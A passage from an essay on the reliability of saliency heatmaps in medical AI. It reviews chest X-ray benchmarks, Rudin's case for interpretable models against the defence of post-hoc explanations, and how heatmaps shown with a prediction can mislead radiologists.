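The factory maps highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one. This gave workers the location they needed to check whether a component was missing. But Senoner and colleagues did not include a group with uninformative maps, so the experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from the maps' content.

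Other forms of explanation may be better for this purpose. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses two studies by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text, in which people saw either highlighted features or similar examples from the data. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. With the tables, people who saw highlighted features scored lower on average than the control group.

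### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Medical heatmaps often appear beside a diagnosis as if they showed where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether they do. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as a reference, and a separate group outlined them again as a human benchmark. The team compared the heatmaps and the benchmark outlines with the reference. Of the seven methods tested, which included integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet121 generally did best.

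On average over the ten findings, even this combination overlapped with the reference about a quarter less than the radiologists' outlines did. In the pointing game, it did 29% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Heatmaps did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected when a program stretches a 14-by-14 grid of values over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. They did better than the human benchmark on two findings. Overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident.

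Accurate classification did not guarantee that the map highlighted the right area. The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues give two possible explanations, which could both be true. The network may have used something other than the device, in which case the map has revealed a fault in the network. Or the network may have used the device and the method failed to show it, in which case a hospital might reject a good model because of a bad map. Overlap with the radiologists' outlines can't distinguish these cases, so the team concludes that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

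Newer clinical work still relies heavily on whether heatmaps look plausible. Clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, at an average of 4.39 out of 5, and noticed attention to artefacts in 9% of them. But all 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review leaves out misclassified ones, where a doctor would most need a warning.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, found that 76 of 87 studies reported better results for people working with AI than for people working alone. It found both positive and negative effects from explanations and from displays of uncertainty. A hospital can therefore have good reason to use a model but lack evidence that adding a heatmap will help.

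### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions with serious consequences call for a model that people can follow directly, not a black box with an explanation attached. Her argument has three main premises:

- Machine learning can cause serious harm, and people who use models they can't follow are liable to make bad mistakes.
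- A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original.
- An accurate model that people can understand is nearly always available, even among neural networks.

Rudin and Carlson (2019) defend the first and third premises in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. The second comes from another 2019 article by Rudin, in which she also objects that saliency maps show only which parts of the input a network uses.

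Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to such criticisms in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They rely on different premises:

- An explanation can be useful without reproducing how a decision came about. Doctors' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.
- Explanations sometimes improve decisions, as in the experiment with radiologists, and can help people predict how a model will respond to a changed input.
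- Human explanations can also be biased or encourage overconfidence. Designers can reduce these risks, for example by having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Rudin's second premise treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. The toy network's gradient of (4, −2) is exactly right at the input (2, 1), although it doesn't replace the network. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, and images are a hard case for it. Rudin and Carlson themselves call deep learning the leading technique in computer vision. A CAM network's last step is easy to follow, but its feature maps remain as opaque as before, and some networks lost accuracy in the conversion. Researchers are still working on better designs, such as *MedicalPatchNet*, a patch-based network for chest X-rays that is meant to be self-explaining.

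Hatherley and colleagues support the defence by citing Senoner and colleagues' general conclusion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps, which weakens the evidence for the defence.

Their comparison with human explanations also has a limit, which they acknowledge in a footnote. A manager might reject a proposal and blame the budget when he really fears for his own position. The budget may be a good reason to reject it, but finding more money would not change his decision. Similarly, a doctor who believes a model diagnosed a lesion because of a highlighted shadow will expect a different answer for a scan without the shadow. If the model was responding to a chest tube, that expectation will be wrong.

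The two sides are easier to reconcile if developers' and doctors' uses of heatmaps are considered separately. The evidence supports heatmaps as a source of hypotheses for developers much better than as grounds for accepting a diagnosis. If a misleading map sends a developer looking for the wrong fault, the developer loses the time it takes to test a false idea. A doctor usually has no way to test what the map suggests, and may treat a healthy patient as a result.

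### A map that arrives with the prediction

Software that returns a heatmap with every prediction shows it to people who did not ask for it and don't know which formula produced it. Suppose a hospital's program shows a radiologist "lung lesion, 92%" and a heatmap labelled "explanation". If a colleague had made the same diagnosis and circled the same area, the radiologist would take the circled area as the colleague's reason. Yang and colleagues argue that people think about AI systems as they think about any other agent, so the radiologist may well read the heatmap as the model's own statement of its reasons.

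But the network did not select the highlighted area as its reason, and a different formula could have highlighted a different area. The map also comes from the same calculation as the diagnosis, so it cannot serve as a second opinion. If a chest tube misled the network, the prediction and the map can both be misleading. Müller found that people tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights an informative area, so a well-placed map could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. The Grad-CAM trust experiment could not reveal this problem because it used only correctly classified photographs.

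Developers could make this misreading less likely by replacing the label "explanation" with a description of what the program measured. For an occlusion map, the program could display "Covering this area lowers the lesion score from 92% to 40%." The radiologist would then know what the colours mean, and anyone with access to the model could check the claim by covering the area and running the model again.
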